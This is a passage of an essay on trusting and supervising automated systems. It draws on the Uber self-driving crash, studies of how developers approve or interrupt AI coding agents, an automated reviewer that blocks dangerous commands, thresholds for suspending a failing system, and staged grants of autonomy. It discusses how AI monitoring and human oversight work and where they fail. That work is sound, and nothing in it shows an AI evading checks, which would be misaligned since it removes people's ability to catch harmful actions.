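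The operator had been streaming a video on her phone for the whole trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

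The operator had largely stopped checking the car, but the failure was not hers alone, because Uber hardly checked her. Its rules forbade using a phone, but supervisors rarely looked at the cabin videos, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Even with so little checking, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

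When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

The home system's operator could check its night desk by sending it staged emergencies at random times, without telling the nurses which ones were staged. One test a week would give each nurse far more practice than one real miss every three years, and the family could see from the results how well the desk works. The operator would have to stop each test before anyone called a real ambulance.

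### How people supervise AI agents

Software developers' use of AI coding agents now provides a lot of evidence about how people supervise AI. These agents write code and take actions such as deleting files or running commands, often after asking for permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

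Anthropic thinks users move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible change, and close to what the woman should do. But an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a dangerous action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The experienced users also chose to keep using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

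Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured whether asking people for approval catches dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

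These are a company's own figures for a feature it wanted people to adopt, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, the automated reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. Adding a person would have helped little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the reviewer missed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, we would expect them to have caught about 16.

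Developers who check code carefully don't necessarily check actions carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so it can't establish cause and effect.

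People seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of its requests for permission to take an action, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. So the woman would probably do better to review a plan for next month's medicines than to approve a stream of small requests.

### When the evidence goes out of date

Drift can be gradual or sudden. The woman may start to use a walking frame that changes how she appears on the radar, or buy a thick rug that muffles her falls. A model can also become less accurate without changing, because the people it now monitors differ from those in its training data. Machine-learning researchers call this concept drift. A software update can change the system in every home overnight.

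An update can also change how people supervise a system. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, though users who had chosen their own setting kept it. If the home system's operator similarly let the system call ambulances directly instead of going through the night desk, the old record would be weaker evidence because it includes the nurses' corrections.

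The woman can't reliably tell from living with the system whether it has changed. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust…*, ran three experiments in which people gave feedback to an AI system whose accuracy stayed constant. Participants thought the system became less accurate over time when the task was to find objects in images, and more accurate when it was to identify the topic of a text. Her feeling that the system "isn't what it was" is therefore a reason to test it, but weak evidence that it has got worse.

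The log is a better guide, as long as it separates old evidence from new. Salako and Muhammad assume in their statistical model that a classifier's decisions come from a stable pattern of use. In their example, each record includes the software version and the conditions, such as a dry city street by day, so that an assessor can select the relevant records. The home system's operator could compare bathroom alarms before and after an update in the same way. The developer could also test every new version on the same recordings of real falls before release. That would show whether the software had become worse at detecting those falls, but not whether the woman had started to fall differently. To detect that change, someone has to keep comparing the log with hospital visits.

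### When to suspend trust

A few failures don't justify abandoning a system that was never claimed to be perfect, but an operator who judges each failure as it happens can always find an excuse for it, so it is better to set a limit on failures in advance. Suppose a housing association has the home system in 100 flats. With two emergencies a year in each flat and a miss rate of 1 in 100, it should expect two missed emergencies a year. If the misses are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k misses in a year as e^(−2) × 2^k / k!.

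| Misses in a year | Chance if the system still misses 1 in 100 | Chance if it now misses 3 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 94% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 85% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 71% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 55% |

If the association suspended the system whenever it missed three emergencies in a year, it would do so needlessly about one year in three. With a limit of six, this would happen about once in 60 years, so six misses are good evidence that something has changed. But a system that had started missing emergencies three times as often would still stay under that limit in 45% of years, so a year with fewer than six misses is only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

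Pooling more homes makes the rule much more sensitive to a rise in the miss rate. If the miss rate doubled, 100 flats would have only a 21% chance of reaching six misses in a year. An operator with 1,000 similar homes expects 20 misses a year and could set its limit at 31, which it would reach by chance in about 1.4% of years. If the miss rate doubled, the 1,000 homes would have about a 94% chance of reaching that limit in a year.

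The rule also has to allow for how many associations use it. If 50 associations each applied the six-miss limit, there would be a 57% chance each year that at least one would suspend a good system. The count also includes only the misses that someone finds, so a more diligent inspector could push an unchanged system over the limit.

These are good reasons to treat suspension as a return to closer supervision while someone investigates, rather than as a verdict on the system. The operator also shouldn't wait for six misses if a single miss reveals a fault that will recur, such as software that can't recognise anyone under a towel.

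The woman can set a stricter limit for herself. At a miss rate of 1 in 100, she has only about a 2% chance of a missed emergency in any one year. The operator should expect a miss in some home, but a miss in hers gives her good reason to suspect a problem there, such as a badly placed sensor. She could wear her pendant until someone has checked.

### Granting powers in steps

Cheng and colleagues describe four stages in the development of AI agents. An agent first advises people, then shares decisions with them, then acts independently in a limited setting under human review, and finally acts independently within policies that people set. They argue that an agent should advance only when there is evidence that it is safe, predictable and aligned with what people intend.

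This is a sound principle, but the middle stages can be dangerous. Uber's car was at a stage where a person had to watch software that usually needed no help. Human supervision adds safety only if it works, so the evidence for each step has to cover the supervisors as well as the software.

The woman could grant the home system its powers one at a time, starting with those whose mistakes are easiest to correct.

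| What the system may do | What someone must show first | What sends it back a step |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest medicine orders to her, and report possible falls to the night desk | It detects a staged fall in every room, and the desk responds | A failed monthly test, after which it isn't in use until someone repairs it |
| Order medicine that the pharmacy will take back, up to a monthly limit | Six suggested orders in a row had the right tablets, quantity and price | A wrong medicine, or an unexplained price rise |
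| Call an ambulance without asking the desk | The current software has handled 299 emergencies in similar homes without a miss, with an acceptable number of needless calls | A change to the fall software, or too many misses under the suspension rule |
| Unlock the door for the crew | It admits real crews and refuses strangers in staged visits | One door opened to the wrong person |

Six good orders are weak evidence, since they rule out only an error rate above 39%. They are probably enough to trust the system with an order that a pharmacist also checks and will take back. For ambulance calls, a trial period in her own home would show whether the sensors work there, but evidence about the miss rate has to come from other homes. In the meantime, the night desk can still call an ambulance, so she isn't left on the floor if she falls.

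Reserving the closest supervision for irreversible actions needn't take much effort. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, though its own model classified them. If the home system orders medicine twelve times in a year, calls one ambulance and unlocks the door once, only two of those 14 actions, the ambulance call and the unlocking, are hard to reverse.

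People don't always match an agent's freedom to the task. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, while differences between activities explained only 2%. Most of the rest was unexplained, and some of it may reflect individuals varying their choices from task to task. Still, some people seem to be generous with every power and others with none. Writing down in advance the conditions for each power would help with both tendencies.

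The woman should be able to take a power away at any time without giving a reason, even though granting one requires evidence. If she withdraws it by mistake, she usually loses some convenience, as long as the night desk is still there. Her preferences may also change as she uses the system. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on coding agents, notes that developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while, and may change their minds after a mistake or when the stakes are different.

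A system can sometimes hand decisions back to people automatically. Claude Code returns to manual approval if its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. But in Anthropic's study people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewer did, so returning to manual approval helps only if the blocks make the user more alert. The home system's operator has a similar problem if it hands decisions back to a night desk it has cut to one tired nurse. It has to keep enough trained staff to take over before it can rely on this step.

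### Whether she could switch it off

Suppose the woman has lived with the home system for five years. The pendant company has closed, her daughter no longer phones every evening, and the woman has forgotten when to take which tablets. Nobody forces her to keep the system, but she couldn't easily manage without it. An observer might count her five years of use as evidence of trust.

Nickel would call that a mistake, because she may only be acquiescing. His examples of acquiescence include using a card system that has replaced every other way to pay for public transport, and living near a nuclear power plant because one's long-time home is there. People may put up with either while thinking it dangerous. For Nickel, trusting a system means expecting it to perform as it should and considering it safe enough to accept if one had a real choice.

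By this standard, someone who can't stop using a system can still trust it. A person with a pacemaker can't safely switch it off, but may be glad to have it and willing to choose it again. The woman trusts the home system if she would still choose it over a good pendant and a daughter who phoned every night. If she would switch it off as soon as the pendant company reopened, she is only putting up with it. She would behave the same way in both cases, so the operator has to ask her. Her answer may be unreliable too, because people who can't leave have a reason to persuade themselves that they are happy to stay.

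Nickel adds that when people have little choice, their trust or distrust has no immediate practical point. In her case, an operator that knows she can't leave also has less reason to look after her interests, so her subscription is no longer a good reason to trust it. If the system misses six emergencies in a year, she may rightly stop trusting it but still have to rely on it, so a rule for suspending trust works only if she has an alternative.

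She can lose that alternative gradually, as Bainbridge's operators lost their skills, without deciding to give it up. Some developers seem to guard against this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. The woman could do the same for one week every few months, sorting her own tablets and wearing a pendant, with her daughter phoning every evening. The radar could stay on as a backup so practising didn't put her at risk.

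Some people can't regain the skills, or never had them. Someone with dementia may never manage her own medicines, however often she practises. To stop using the system, she needs another operator or a carer who can take over. The current operator could make that possible by giving several months' notice before it closes, keeping an up-to-date list of medicines that a carer can read, and letting her take her records to a competitor. The family should try the handover once while the home system is still working. If the carer can't find the tablets or nobody answers the pendant, the family can fix the problem before they have to switch the system off.
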